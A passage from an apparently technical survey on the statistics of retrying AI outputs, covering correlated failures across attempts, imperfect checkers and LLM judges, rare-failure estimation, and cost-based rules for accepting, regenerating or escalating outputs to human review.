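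Iyengar compared the methods on results from 175 software agents on SWE-bench Verified, treating each agent as one attempt. Each method used a random selection of agents to predict the share of issues that at least one agent would solve as more agents were added. The errors are averages in percentage points.

| Agents in the pilot | Beta | Non-parametric | Power law | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
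| 16 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| 32 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 7.5 |

The beta distribution did worse than the non-parametric method because it put too little weight on issues that no agent could solve. The test used different agents, so it shows how well the methods handle difficult tasks but is weaker evidence about repeated runs of one agent.

### Uncertainty from tasks and from runs

The standard way to measure uncertainty in ρ is to resample tasks. The team draws M tasks at random from the pilot, with repeats allowed, keeps all the attempts at each, and recalculates ρ. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form a confidence interval. Resampling individual attempts instead would treat attempts at the same task as independent and make the interval too narrow.

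For the six tasks, this interval runs from 0 to 1. About 3% of resamples contain only the three more successful tasks or only the three less successful ones, which makes the estimate zero or negative. About another 9% contain only tasks that always succeeded or always failed, which makes the estimate 1. The estimate of 0.77 from six tasks is therefore useful only as a worked example of the calculation.

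This difficulty remains even with many attempts. Bay and Yearick had 10,000 attempts per problem for Llama-3-70B on GSM8K, yet their interval for the correlation was 0.24 to 0.54. Even resampled intervals can be too narrow. Huang simulated 64 datasets with known true values under each of several designs. In two of 13 checks, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value for only 54 of the 64 datasets.

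When a team compares two agents on the same tasks, the tasks are fixed and only the runs vary, so an agent's score from one run over all M tasks has variance s(1 − s)(1 − ρ)/M. With 500 tasks, s = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points.

That is close to what *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found in 60,000 agent runs. Those runs are also the source of the 12 coding configurations in Huang's cost comparison. Standard deviations exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero, and a configuration's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. If each agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a difference of less than about 4 points between single runs of two agents could easily be chance.

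If scores vary between runs much more than the same formula predicts from the variation within individual tasks, something probably affected many tasks in the same run, such as an outage or a change at the provider.

### Costs that the pilot can and cannot show

The pilot can be used directly to estimate completion and spending for any cap up to n. If a task had x successes in n attempts, the chance that K of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

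1 − C(n − x, K) / C(n, K).

Averaging this over tasks gives the expected completion, as long as later retries behave like the recorded attempts. This estimate is better than putting each task's measured success rate into the independence formula, because Huang shows that doing so underestimates completion for caps of two or more. The table uses the six tasks.

| Cap | Completed, from recorded attempts | Completed, from measured rates | Average attempts per task |
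|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 56.7% | 55.3% | 1.50 |
| 3 | 60.0% | 58.0% | 1.93 |
| 4 | 63.3% | 59.8% | 2.33 |
| 5 | 66.7% | 61.2% | 2.70 |

The last row is the least reliable. Like the fourth attempt in Huang's OpenHands data, it depends on tasks with exactly one success, and here there is only one such task. If n₀ tasks had no successes and n₁ had exactly one, the marginal cost of the last recorded attempt is 1 + n × n₀/n₁ attempts per extra completion, or 11 here. Without that one task, the marginal cost would be undefined. For the same reason, 905 of Huang's 20,000 resamples for one τ²-bench configuration gave no finite cost for the fourth attempt. A pilot should therefore have more attempts per task than the largest cap the team is considering.

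Beyond n attempts, tasks with no successes cause the most trouble. A task with success rate p fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible at the 95% level:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 100 failures, the success rate could still be as high as about 3%. After five, the approximation is too rough, and the exact limit is 45%. The lower limit stays at zero however many failures there are, so a pilot cannot distinguish an impossible task from one that succeeds very rarely.

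For this reason, a pilot also can't establish the expected cost of retrying without a cap, which may depend almost entirely on the hardest task. If one task out of 100 fails all 100 of its attempts, it could add as little as a third of an attempt to the average over all tasks, or it could make that average infinite if the task can never succeed.

### Predicting results for larger budgets

Researchers often want to know what a model could do with thousands of attempts per task when they can run only ten or a hundred. The simplest method fits a power law to the success curve from these attempts and extends it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, criticise the usual regression for treating points on the curve as independent measurements, although they all come from the same attempts. They also warn that a power law may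 hold only for large numbers of attempts, so the early part of the curve can have the wrong slope for extrapolation.

For example, suppose the share of unsolved tasks after k attempts is 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term is larger at small k and the second at large k. A power law fitted to the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.24% of tasks will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true share is 2.6%.

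In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues proposed an alternative. They estimated each problem's success rate, sorted the rates into bins and fitted a beta distribution to the number of problems in each bin. Kazdan and colleagues, who include Schaeffer, found that binning distorts the fit. When they tried the method on success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the fitted distribution had too much weight near zero.

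Their own method fits the beta-binomial distribution to the raw counts, then averages 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution. It also takes most of its samples from the hardest problems. For a related estimator, they show that the best number of samples for a problem is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), which is largest when p is about 1/(2k). To predict results for 100 attempts, a problem with a success rate of 0.5% should get nearly 5,000 times as many samples as one with a rate of 10%. Because nobody knows the rates in advance, their procedure keeps sampling whichever problem looks hardest so far.

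Kazdan and colleagues tested predictions made from 1 to 100 samples per problem against results from 10,000 samples per problem. They report that their method was at least as accurate as earlier ones for every model, budget and number of attempts they tried. On real data, they could not easily separate the benefit of adaptive sampling from the benefit of the better fit. In simulations, adaptive sampling helped most when a few very hard problems were mixed with many easy ones.

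The beta-binomial fit did worse in Iyengar's tests. Using 32 attempts per task on MATH and CodeContests, it predicted results for up to 8,192 attempts with an average error of 3.3 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a power law. The studies used different data, pilot sizes and measures of error, so neither shows which method is better in general. A cautious team can use both and collect more attempts if their predictions differ widely.

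### When the labels are wrong

Teams sometimes use the checker's verdicts as correctness labels, which changes ρ. If the checker accepts correct outputs with probability τ and wrong ones with probability f on every task, a task with success rate p has a pass rate of f + (τ − f)p, and the variance of pass rates is (τ − f)² times the variance of success rates.

With τ = 1 and f = 0.2, easy tasks in the running example pass 92% of the time and hard ones 28%. The average pass rate is 0.6, its variance is 0.1024, and the correlation calculated from verdicts is 0.1024/0.24 = 0.43 instead of 0.64. This lower value correctly predicts that a retry after a rejection will pass 34% of the time, but it can't be used to predict how often the retry will be correct, which is 18% of the time.

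If the team knows τ and f, it can recover the true figures. The average success rate is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5, the variance is 0.1024/0.8² = 0.16, and ρ is 0.64 again.

That correction fails if the labels are much less accurate on some tasks than on others. Suppose every task has a success rate of 0.5, but the tests for a tenth of the tasks reject everything. The true ρ is zero, but the estimate from the labels is 0.09, and a tenth of the tasks look impossible. More attempts would only strengthen that impression. Someone on the team should read outputs from tasks that never pass and a random sample of accepted ones.

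### Using repeated judgments in place of labels

If labelling every output is too expensive, a team can have a language model judge each output several times instead. A latent class model treats whether each output is correct as hidden, and uses the pattern of approvals to estimate the share of correct outputs and the judge's false acceptance and false rejection rates. If the judge is reasonably accurate, correct outputs tend to get many more approvals than wrong ones.

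The standard version assumes that verdicts on the same output are independent, given whether the output is correct. This assumption fails when a convincing mistake fools a judge ten times out of ten. The model then counts the ten approvals as strong evidence that the output is correct, and so underestimates the judge's error rate.

Zhang and Martinez give each output its own approval probability, drawn from one beta distribution for correct outputs and another for wrong ones. This adds one unknown, the correlation between verdicts on outputs with the same true state. This correlation is separate from ρ, which concerns attempts at the same task.

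The extra unknown raises the number of verdicts needed per output. With N verdicts, an output can receive from 0 to N approvals. The probabilities of these N + 1 results must add up to 1, so at most N of them are independent. Three verdicts are enough to estimate the three original unknowns. Estimating the correlation as well takes at least four, but four can leave two solutions. In one of the paper's examples, the following descriptions predict exactly the same results for four verdicts.

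| | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are correct | 50% | 25% |
| False acceptance rate | 15% | 38% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation between verdicts | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A fifth verdict distinguishes them, and Zhang and Martinez prove that five verdicts are enough except in rare special cases. The proof assumes an unlimited number of outputs, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate from a small pilot.

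The test of the new statistical model used 250 answers with human labels, seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters as judges, three prompts and ten verdicts per answer. On the easier benchmark, the correlation between repeated verdicts was 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all 42 combinations of judge, prompt and benchmark, the standard model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from human labels. The new model's interval contained it in 90% of cases on the easier benchmark and 57% on the harder one.

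Strong correlation remains a problem even for the better model. In simulations where the two error rates added up to 25%, the average estimate of that sum from ten verdicts per output was about 15% when the correlation was 0.75, and 6% when it was 0.90. If a judge nearly always repeats its first verdict, more verdicts can't show whether the first was right.

A small set of human labels makes the estimated share of correct answers more accurate. When the researchers supplied labels for 10% of the answers, the average error in this estimate fell from 12 percentage points to 3 in the cases where the judge approved correct answers more often than wrong ones, and from 27 points to 4 in the others. They chose the labelled answers to match the true proportion of correct ones, so a random sample would be less useful than these results suggest. The labels didn't help identify which of the remaining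 answers were correct, because knowing whether one answer is correct reveals little about another that the same judge rates as highly.

### From a pilot to a plan

Iyengar combines many of these estimates in a procedure called SPLIT, which chooses how to divide a fixed budget between attempts, models and checks.

1. Collect a labelled pilot, usually 8 to 64 attempts per task, with the checker's verdict or score for each output.
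2. Fit a distribution of success rates for each model. For several models, also estimate how closely their success rates follow each other across tasks.
3. Estimate the checker's true and false acceptance rates. The simplest version uses one true acceptance rate for all tasks and lets the false acceptance rate vary. Another lets both vary with the difficulty of the task.
4. List the possible plans, such as one model or a mixture of two, with one, three, five or nine judge calls per output.
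5. Calculate how many attempts each plan can afford. With a budget of 16 units and a cost of one unit per attempt or judge call, one call per output allows eight attempts, and three calls allow four.
6. Predict the share of tasks that each plan will end with a correct output, using the formulas for imperfect checkers, and choose the highest.

Iyengar tested the procedure by calibrating it on half the tasks in each dataset and using the chosen plan on the other half. The table shows regret, the difference in percentage points between the chosen plan's success rate and that of the best plan in hindsight.

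| Tasks and checker | SPLIT | SPLIT assuming independent errors | A fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated checker | 0.54 | 1.69 | 12.35 (strongest model) |
| CodeContests, simulated checker | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.99 (strongest model) |
| CodeContests, real tests | 0.62 | 1.46 | 0.94 (strongest model) |
| MATH-500, model judges | 0.06 | 0.23 | 1.69 (nine judge calls) |
| GPQA, model judges | 0.02 | 0.53 | 3.84 (nine judge calls) |
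| SWE-bench Verified, scored patches | 0.33 | not tested | 2.62 (fixed threshold) |

Some of these comparisons overstate SPLIT's advantage. Using only the strongest model lost 12 points on MATH because small budgets didn't cover even one attempt, which left no answer to submit. A real team would have switched to the cheaper model. On CodeContests with real tests, the difference between SPLIT and the strongest model could be due to chance.

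The version of SPLIT also matters. On SWE-bench Verified, regret was 0.33 points when checker accuracy could vary between tasks and 2.36 when it couldn't, which is hardly better than a fixed threshold. A method that chose between the two versions automatically had a regret of 0.56. It fitted both to half of each task's attempts and kept the one that better predicted the results of all the attempts.

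SPLIT often chose a good plan even when its forecasts were poor. In the MATH test, its largest error over the available plans averaged 11 points, yet the regret was only half a point. Most of the error came from differences between the two halves of the tasks, which affected all plans alike. For example, a method that predicts 50% and 46% for two plans that achieve 40% and 37% still ranks them correctly.

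SPLIT had mixed results at forecasting. With a simulated imperfect checker, its average error was 1.9 points, compared with 7.6 for a power law, which kept predicting growth after success had levelled off. With real tests, its advantage was about half a point. When the system submitted the highest-scoring patch, SPLIT's error was 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for the power law.

The longest test with a single agent reached only 16 attempts per issue, because Iyengar found no public data with many more. In the 175-agent test, every method badly underestimated what the newer agents would solve when the pilot contained only a few of the oldest ones, so a team should repeat its pilot when it changes models.

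### Rare failures in near-perfect models

If the model is nearly always right, a pilot of ordinary size will contain almost no failures. Even if 300 tasks run without a failure, 1% of tasks could still fail every time. To estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million, a team would need about ten million random samples.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) reduce this number by searching for inputs that make failures likely. They turned GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. A version counted as a failure if the majority of several answers was wrong.

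The failures clustered on a few values. In a problem about juggling, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one about sweetened coffee, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water, because the model converted cups to teaspoons instead of using the ratio. Majority voting over more answers removed occasional mistakes but not these repeated ones.

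The method starts by sampling all values equally. After each round, it raises the probability of values that appeared in failures, so later rounds concentrate on difficult inputs. The final estimate corrects for this by weighting each failure by the value's original probability divided by its new one. For example, suppose a value appears in 1% of problems and causes failure 10% of the time, and nothing else causes failures. A thousand ordinary samples would contain about one failure. If half the samples use that value, there are about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.1%, which is correct and based on 50 failures instead of one.

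In the most favourable case, with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer model calls than with ordinary sampling. On another template, they estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a difference that a normal benchmark would almost certainly miss. They simulated repeated answers by drawing from 16 to 40 stored outputs per problem and left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to measure. The failure rates they could measure precisely were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, so the tests did not reach the 1 in 100,000 in the paper's title.

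The search also requires a team to know which features of a task to vary and to calculate the right answer for every version. A team can do this for invoices or unit conversions, but bug reports have no template to vary, so the team would first have to find out what its rare failures have in common.

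## Choosing between accepting, regenerating and human review

A team that has estimated its success rates and its checker's errors still has to decide whether to accept each output, pay a person to review it, generate another one, or give up on the task. The cheapest choice depends on how likely the output is to be wrong, and that probability changes as rejections accumulate.

### Accepting or reviewing a single output

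Let e be the probability that an output is wrong, L the loss from accepting a wrong output, and H the cost of human review, including any correction. If the reviewer always returns a correct result, review costs H and acceptance costs eL on average, so the team should accept when e is below H/L. With a loss of 10 and a review cost of 3, it should accept any output with less than a 30% chance of being wrong.

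This is a form of Chow's rule, which comes from work on machines that read printed characters and can decline to name an unclear one. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for declining and how the error rate depends on the share of inputs declined. If an error costs 1 and declining costs c, the machine should answer only when its best guess has a probability of at least 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where the machine answers whenever the probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. A team likewise needs to know only whether e is above or below its threshold.

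*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, points out that the option to decline is worthless if it costs too much, because answering every time then costs less. In the running example, the checker accepts every correct output (τ = 1) and a fifth of the wrong ones (f = 0.2), and a passing output is at most 64% likely to be wrong. If accepting a wrong output incurs a loss of 10, the expected loss from accepting a passing output is at most 6.4, so reviewing it can't be worthwhile if the review costs more than that.

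*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. In a retry loop, the obvious mistake is to use the same error probability for every pass. In the running example, 17% of passes on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 48% on the second. With a threshold of 30%, the team should accept a pass on the first attempt but not on the second.

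### A rule for the whole sequence

Regeneration makes the decision harder because the value of another attempt depends on what the team would do after it. Let c be the cost of an attempt and G the cost of giving up. After r rejections, let s_r be the probability that the next attempt passes, e_r the probability that such a pass is wrong, and W_r the lowest expected cost from that point on. Then

W_r = min{H, G, c + s_r × min(e_r L, H, G) + (1 − s_r) × W_(r+1)}.

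The first two entries are the costs of calling a person and of giving up, and the third is the cost of another attempt. If that attempt passes, the team accepts the output, has it reviewed or gives up, whichever is cheapest. If it fails, the team faces the same decision with one more rejection. Spending on earlier attempts doesn't appear because no choice can recover it. Accepting a rejected output is not an option, since with τ = 1 every rejected output is wrong.

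The team accounts for the history by updating s_r and e_r with Bayes' rule after each rejection. For fresh retries, only the number of rejections matters. With a cap of K attempts, W_K is the smaller of H and G, and the team calculates the earlier values backwards from W_K.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), a preprint, applies a recursion of this kind to one answer in progress. As a small model writes, the software updates the probability that the finished answer will be correct, and may hand the task to a larger model. In a simulation, the small model was right 60% of the time and the larger one 90%. The recursive rule handed over 40% of the tasks and reached 96.0% accuracy. A simpler rule, which ignored the value of waiting for more evidence, handed over 68% and reached 93.4% at a higher cost. Shaikh warns that accuracy exceeds 90% because the simulation assumes the larger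 model is equally reliable on easy and hard tasks. The theory covers only one attempt by each model.

### The running example

Suppose an attempt costs 0.2, a wrong accepted output costs 10, review costs 3 and always gives a correct result, and giving up costs 4.

A team that knows only the average success rate of 0.5 would calculate that an attempt passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, and that a pass is wrong with probability 0.1/0.6, or one in six. Regenerating until an output passes would take an average of 1/0.6 = 1.67 attempts and cost 0.33. The expected loss from a wrong output would be 10/6 = 1.67, so the total would seem to be 2.0. This is well below the cost of review, so the team would see no reason to use human review.

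The actual cost has to be worked out separately for each kind of task.

- An easy task passes with probability 0.92, so it takes 1.09 attempts, costing 0.22. The accepted output is wrong with probability 0.02/0.92, which adds another 0.22. The total is 0.43.
- A hard task passes with probability 0.28, so it takes 3.57 attempts, costing 0.71. The accepted output is wrong with probability 0.18/0.28, which adds 6.43. The total is 7.14.

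The average is 3.8, nearly twice the estimate and more than the cost of giving every task to a person.

We can find a better policy by starting with a task whose first attempt failed. Accepting a pass on the second attempt has an expected loss of 4.77, and accepting a later pass is worse. Review costs only 3, so the team would review any later pass anyway. Every option therefore costs at least 3, and each further attempt adds 0.2. The team should call a person immediately, which makes W_1 = 3.

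On the first attempt, a pass has an expected loss of 1.67, so the team should accept it. This gives

W_0 = 0.2 + 0.6 × 1.67 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4,

which is lower than 3 for a person and 4 for giving up. The best policy for a loop that stops at the first pass is to make one attempt, accept a pass and send a rejection to a person.

| Policy | Cost if every task had a rate of 0.5 | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
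| A person from the start | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| One attempt, then a person | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Two attempts, then a person | 2.16 | 2.72 |
| Four attempts, then a person | 2.03 | 3.23 |
| Regenerate until something passes | 2.00 | 3.79 |

The policies in the table accept every pass. Each additional attempt lowers the cost under the independence assumption, but in the mixed collection each one after the first raises it. A team relying on the average success rate would choose the most expensive policy in the table.

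### Where the choice changes

The best policy depends strongly on the loss from a wrong accepted output. With the other costs fixed, the recursive rule gives these ranges.

| Loss from a wrong accepted output | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 3.6 | Regenerate until something passes |
| 3.6 to 5.1 | Two attempts (three near the bottom of the range), then a person |
| 5.1 to 16 | One attempt, then a person |
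| Above 16 | A person from the start |

The upper limit of 16 is where the cost of the one-attempt policy, 1.4 + 0.1L, reaches 3.

If the loss stays at 10, the best choice depends on the review cost. Below 2, the team should give every task to a person. Between 2 and 4, it should make one attempt first. Above 4, giving up after a rejection costs less than review, and the total cost stays at 2.8. A second attempt isn't worthwhile at any review cost, because the team can always give up for 4. It would become worthwhile only if review and giving up both cost more than about 5.3.

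If the average success rate stays at 0.5, a higher failure correlation ρ means a wider spread of difficulty. After one rejection, making a second attempt and then calling a person costs 2.4 + 2.2ρ, compared with 3 for calling a person immediately. The second attempt is therefore worthwhile only if ρ is below 0.27, as it is when success rates all lie between 0.24 and 0.76. Measured correlations for recent and older models ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, although the models' average success rates differed from 0.5.

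The checker's errors matter even more. After one rejection in the running example, the next attempt is correct 18% of the time. Its cost, with a person as the fallback, is

0.2 + 0.82f × 10 + 0.82(1 − f) × 3 = 2.66 + 5.74f.

This is below 3 only if f is below 6%. If f is below 1.6%, the team should regenerate until an output passes, because even on a hard task an attempt costs little compared with the review it may avoid. With a perfect checker, the average cost of that policy would be 1.1.

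In practice, an attempt often costs much less than human work. In the OpenHands runs that Huang analysed, raising the cap from one attempt to four produced more completions, and each additional completion cost about $4.97 on average. A developer would rarely fix a software issue for that price. If the tests were perfect, it would be easy to justify allowing four attempts before calling a developer. The main reason to stop earlier is that wrong patches can pass the tests.

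### Another attempt after a pass

A retry loop normally stops at the first attempt that passes, but further attempts can show whether a task is easy. Suppose the team makes a second attempt whenever the first passes. It accepts the first output if the second attempt also passes, and otherwise sends the task to a person. Both attempts pass on 85% of easy tasks and 8% of hard ones, so the accepted output is wrong 7% of the time, compared with 17% after a single pass. The second attempt adds 0.12 to spending per task, and more tasks go to review, but the total cost falls from 2.40 to 2.28.

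The benefit disappears if the checker's mistakes cluster on certain tasks, as in the earlier example where the tests are useless for a fifth of each kind of task and perfect for the rest. On tasks with useless tests, a second pass gives no evidence about whether the output is correct. On the other tasks, the output that passed first is already correct, so a failed second attempt only sends good work to review. The policy then costs 2.74, while accepting the first pass still costs 2.40. A team should find out how its checker's errors are distributed before requiring a second pass.

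### What correlation leaves unchanged

The one-attempt policy costs 2.4 in both columns of the policy table because correlation changes how likely a retry is to fail after a rejection, and this policy never retries. More generally, if a team accepts single outputs without considering earlier results, its expected loss depends only on the average error rate. At a 5% error rate, a hundred accepted outputs contain five wrong ones on average, whatever the value of ρ.

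The spread around that average does change. If the errors of any two outputs have correlation ρ, the number of errors among N outputs has standard deviation

√(N × e(1 − e) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]).

For 100 outputs and e = 0.05, the standard deviation of the number of errors is 2.2 if the errors are independent and 12 if ρ = 0.3. The higher figure applies only if all 100 outputs share a source of error, as when a company answers the same question for 100 customers. If the outputs come from 100 unrelated tasks, the lower figure applies, even though repeated attempts at each task would be correlated. With ten outputs for each of ten unrelated tasks, the standard deviation is 4.2.

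A standard deviation of 12 around an average of 5 implies a very lopsided distribution. If error rates across batches follow a beta distribution with ρ = 0.3, about 62% of batches contain no errors and about 8% contain more than 20. If errors were independent, fewer than 1% of batches would have none, and practically no batches would have more than 20.

A business that handles thousands of unrelated batches and pays a fixed amount per error can ignore this spread, because its total cost will be close to the expected cost. The spread matters when losses grow faster than the number of errors. For example, twenty wrong invoices are more likely to end a contract if they all go to one client than if twenty clients get one each. The spread also matters to a team that has to keep money or staff in reserve for corrections.

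Errors are easier to catch by sampling when they are concentrated in a few batches. If half the outputs in a batch are wrong, a person who reads five at random will find at least one error 97% of the time. Reading five from every batch may therefore prevent most of the very large losses, even though it catches few isolated mistakes.

### What reaches the reviewers

So far, we have assumed that human review costs 3 and never fails. Both assumptions are less plausible for tasks that reach reviewers after one rejection, because 90% of those tasks are hard.

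Suppose human review costs 1 unit for an easy task and 5 for a hard one, and reviewing a random task costs 3 on average. If 90% of tasks rejected once are hard, reviewing one of them costs 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 on average. Giving up costs 4, so a team that used the overall average of 3 would wrongly choose review. The team should measure review costs on the tasks that will reach its reviewers.

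Reviewers' mistakes add to the cost in the same way. If a reviewer returns a wrong result with probability m, a task sent for review costs H + mL. In the running example, an error rate of 10% raises the cost of review from 3 to 4, the same as the cost of giving up. Shaikh's model includes the same term for errors by the larger model.

#### Mistakes that both the checker and the reviewer miss

When people review outputs that have passed the checker, the relevant error rate is the share of the checker's misses that they also miss. Call this share u. Review of a pass then prevents an expected loss of (1 − u)eL, so it is worth its cost only if

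e > H / ((1 − u)L).

With perfect reviewers, the threshold in the running example is 30%. If reviewers miss half of the mistakes that got past the tests, the threshold rises to 60%. An output that passes on the second attempt, which is wrong 48% of the time, would then cost 4.77 to accept and 5.38 to review, so giving up would cost less than either. A reviewer's error rate on ordinary outputs can be a poor guide to u, because the mistakes that pass the tests may also be the hardest for people to see.

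*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compared the concerns that people and AI tools raised about instruction files for coding agents. In 109 of the 139 cases where a person and an AI tool had reviewed the same AI-written file, the person raised a concern that the tool had missed. Three AI reviewers with access to the full repository together found only 6.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. People commented more on missing content, while the tools concentrated on formatting and broken references. So human review can add a good deal to a check by a language model, but these figures don't include the problems that both missed.

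Planting known errors makes it possible to count how many a reviewer misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 known errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were passages deleted from the papers. Litvak didn't test human reviewers or count false alarms. A team could test its own staff the same way, by adding outputs to the review queue that contain mistakes its tests are known to miss.

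Human reviewers may also lack the time to look in the right place. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of research papers. One noted that an AI reviewer had found a possible fault in the core data by reading raw code that a human reviewer would not have opened. Another thought an AI reviewer's criticism seemed correct but hadn't read all of the code needed to confirm it. These individual remarks don't show how often such faults go unchecked.

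#### The price of review and a limited number of reviewers

The cost of review varies widely between kinds of work. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) estimates from salary data that one human review of a research proposal costs $54.90, about 12,000 times as much as having a language model compare two proposals. Chan and Allen put the cost of inspecting an image at about $0.28. Neither figure includes the cost of correcting any errors the reviewer finds.

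Reviewers may not be able to take every rejected task. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and its reviewers can handle 25, but 40 fail on the first attempt. If the team gives up on the other 15, its average cost rises from 2.40 to 2.55 per task. If it instead retries all 40 to shorten the queue, about 14 pass, but nearly half of those have wrong outputs, and the average cost rises to 2.74. A shorter review queue after more retries therefore doesn't by itself mean the work is better.

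When reviewers can't see everything, the team also has to decide what they see first. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that the riskiest outputs are not always the best choice, because a person may be unable to correct them. They rank each output by

risk × ease of correction × severity / cost of review.

The test used 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong. With capacity to review 20% of the answers, ranking by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and the new ranking left 60.0%. But ranking by risk selected only about 43 wrong answers that the available evidence could correct, while the new ranking selected about 102. As a result, 88.1% of the wrong answers stayed uncorrected when ranked by risk, compared with 71.6% under the new ranking.

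That gain came partly from leaving difficult errors alone. The new ranking sent none of the answers that overstated a claim's scope for review. It also left more error unreviewed when Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity. The study used fixed rules instead of human reviewers, and it used those rules to determine which errors were correctable. It ranked existing answers and did not regenerate any. In a retry loop, the same concern about difficult errors applies to tasks that have failed several times, because whatever caused the failures may also make the tasks slow for a person to fix.

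### Studies of escalation

Escalation means passing a decision from a model to a person or a stronger model. Recent experiments test whether models or added software can escalate at the right time, but few involve repeated attempts.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) asked eight language models to make predictions and then either act on them or escalate them to a person. The four main datasets covered hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. In most conditions, each model saw 250 cases, along with the accuracy of a simple prediction rule for cases of that type. The study then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. Chow's rule puts this threshold at 1 − H/L for every model.

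The models' thresholds varied widely, from 53% for GPT-5-mini to 91% for GPT-5-nano. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, the estimated threshold exceeded 100%, so they would escalate more than half their predictions even if every prediction were right. Without the accuracy information, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments.

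Telling a model the costs helped most when it also reasoned before deciding. If an error costs four times as much as escalation, the model should escalate when its prediction has less than a 75% chance of being correct. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time at first and 87.1% when it was told the costs and reasoned first, while Qwen3.5-9B improved from 62.0% to 78.8%. After training on worked cost calculations, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no mistakes when it was told the accuracy, but without that information it made the right choice only about 84% of the time. The study allows one prediction per case, so it doesn't test whether models would update their estimates after a rejection.

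*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) tested a system that could regenerate an answer once. A small model answered a multiple-choice question, a larger model answered it again if confidence was low, and the system called a person if it was too uncertain. The main test paired Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and set the penalty for calling a person at a tenth of the penalty for an error. The system adjusted its thresholds over 1,000 questions, using the correct answers it received after each call.

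The combined system had a lower total cost than either model with human help on three of four datasets, including one of the two medical ones. The result on the other medical dataset was unclear, probably because the confidence scores were poor. On easy science questions, the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost more than doubled when the larger model judged the small model's answer, compared with using the larger model for everything. This judging step brought no clear benefit on either medical dataset. The study assumes that the person always knows the right answer, and it does not include second attempts with the same model.

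#### Escalation in content moderation

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, studied moderation, where a language model decides whether a post or video breaks a platform's rules. They trained a small statistical model to predict whether each decision was right from the language model's token probabilities and stated confidence. Decisions with a low predicted chance of being right went to a person. They calculated the cost of review from reviewers' time and wages, and the cost of an error from the expected loss of customers. A review cost about 64% as much as an error, so it saves money only when a decision is more than about 64% likely to be wrong.

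On a set of text posts on which GPT-4o-mini made 150 errors, Bachar and colleagues report a cost of $127 without review, $132 with the best simple confidence measure and $38 with their method. But their formula subtracts the cost of every caught error from a total that already excludes it. The $127 implies about $0.85 per error and therefore $0.54 per review. At that price, the 148 reviews their method required would cost about $80, more than twice the reported total. The formula implies that the method caught about 100 of the errors. Reviews and missed errors together would then cost about $123, so nearly all the reported saving disappears.

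The method still did much better than the simple measure, which requested 331 reviews and would cost about $219 by the same calculation. When review costs almost two-thirds as much as an error, a team loses money by sending too many correct decisions for human review. The experiment retried only malformed outputs and ran at temperature zero, so it doesn't model regeneration after a wrong decision.

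The length of a model's reasoning is a simpler signal for escalation. In *White Elephants and Cash Cows*, work included in a doctoral thesis, Zellinger (2026) reports that referring questions with long reasoning to a person raised accuracy on the rest to over 99% for Qwen3 235B-A22B and 97% for DeepSeek R1. It brought no improvement for OpenAI's o3, so a signal that works for one model may fail for another.

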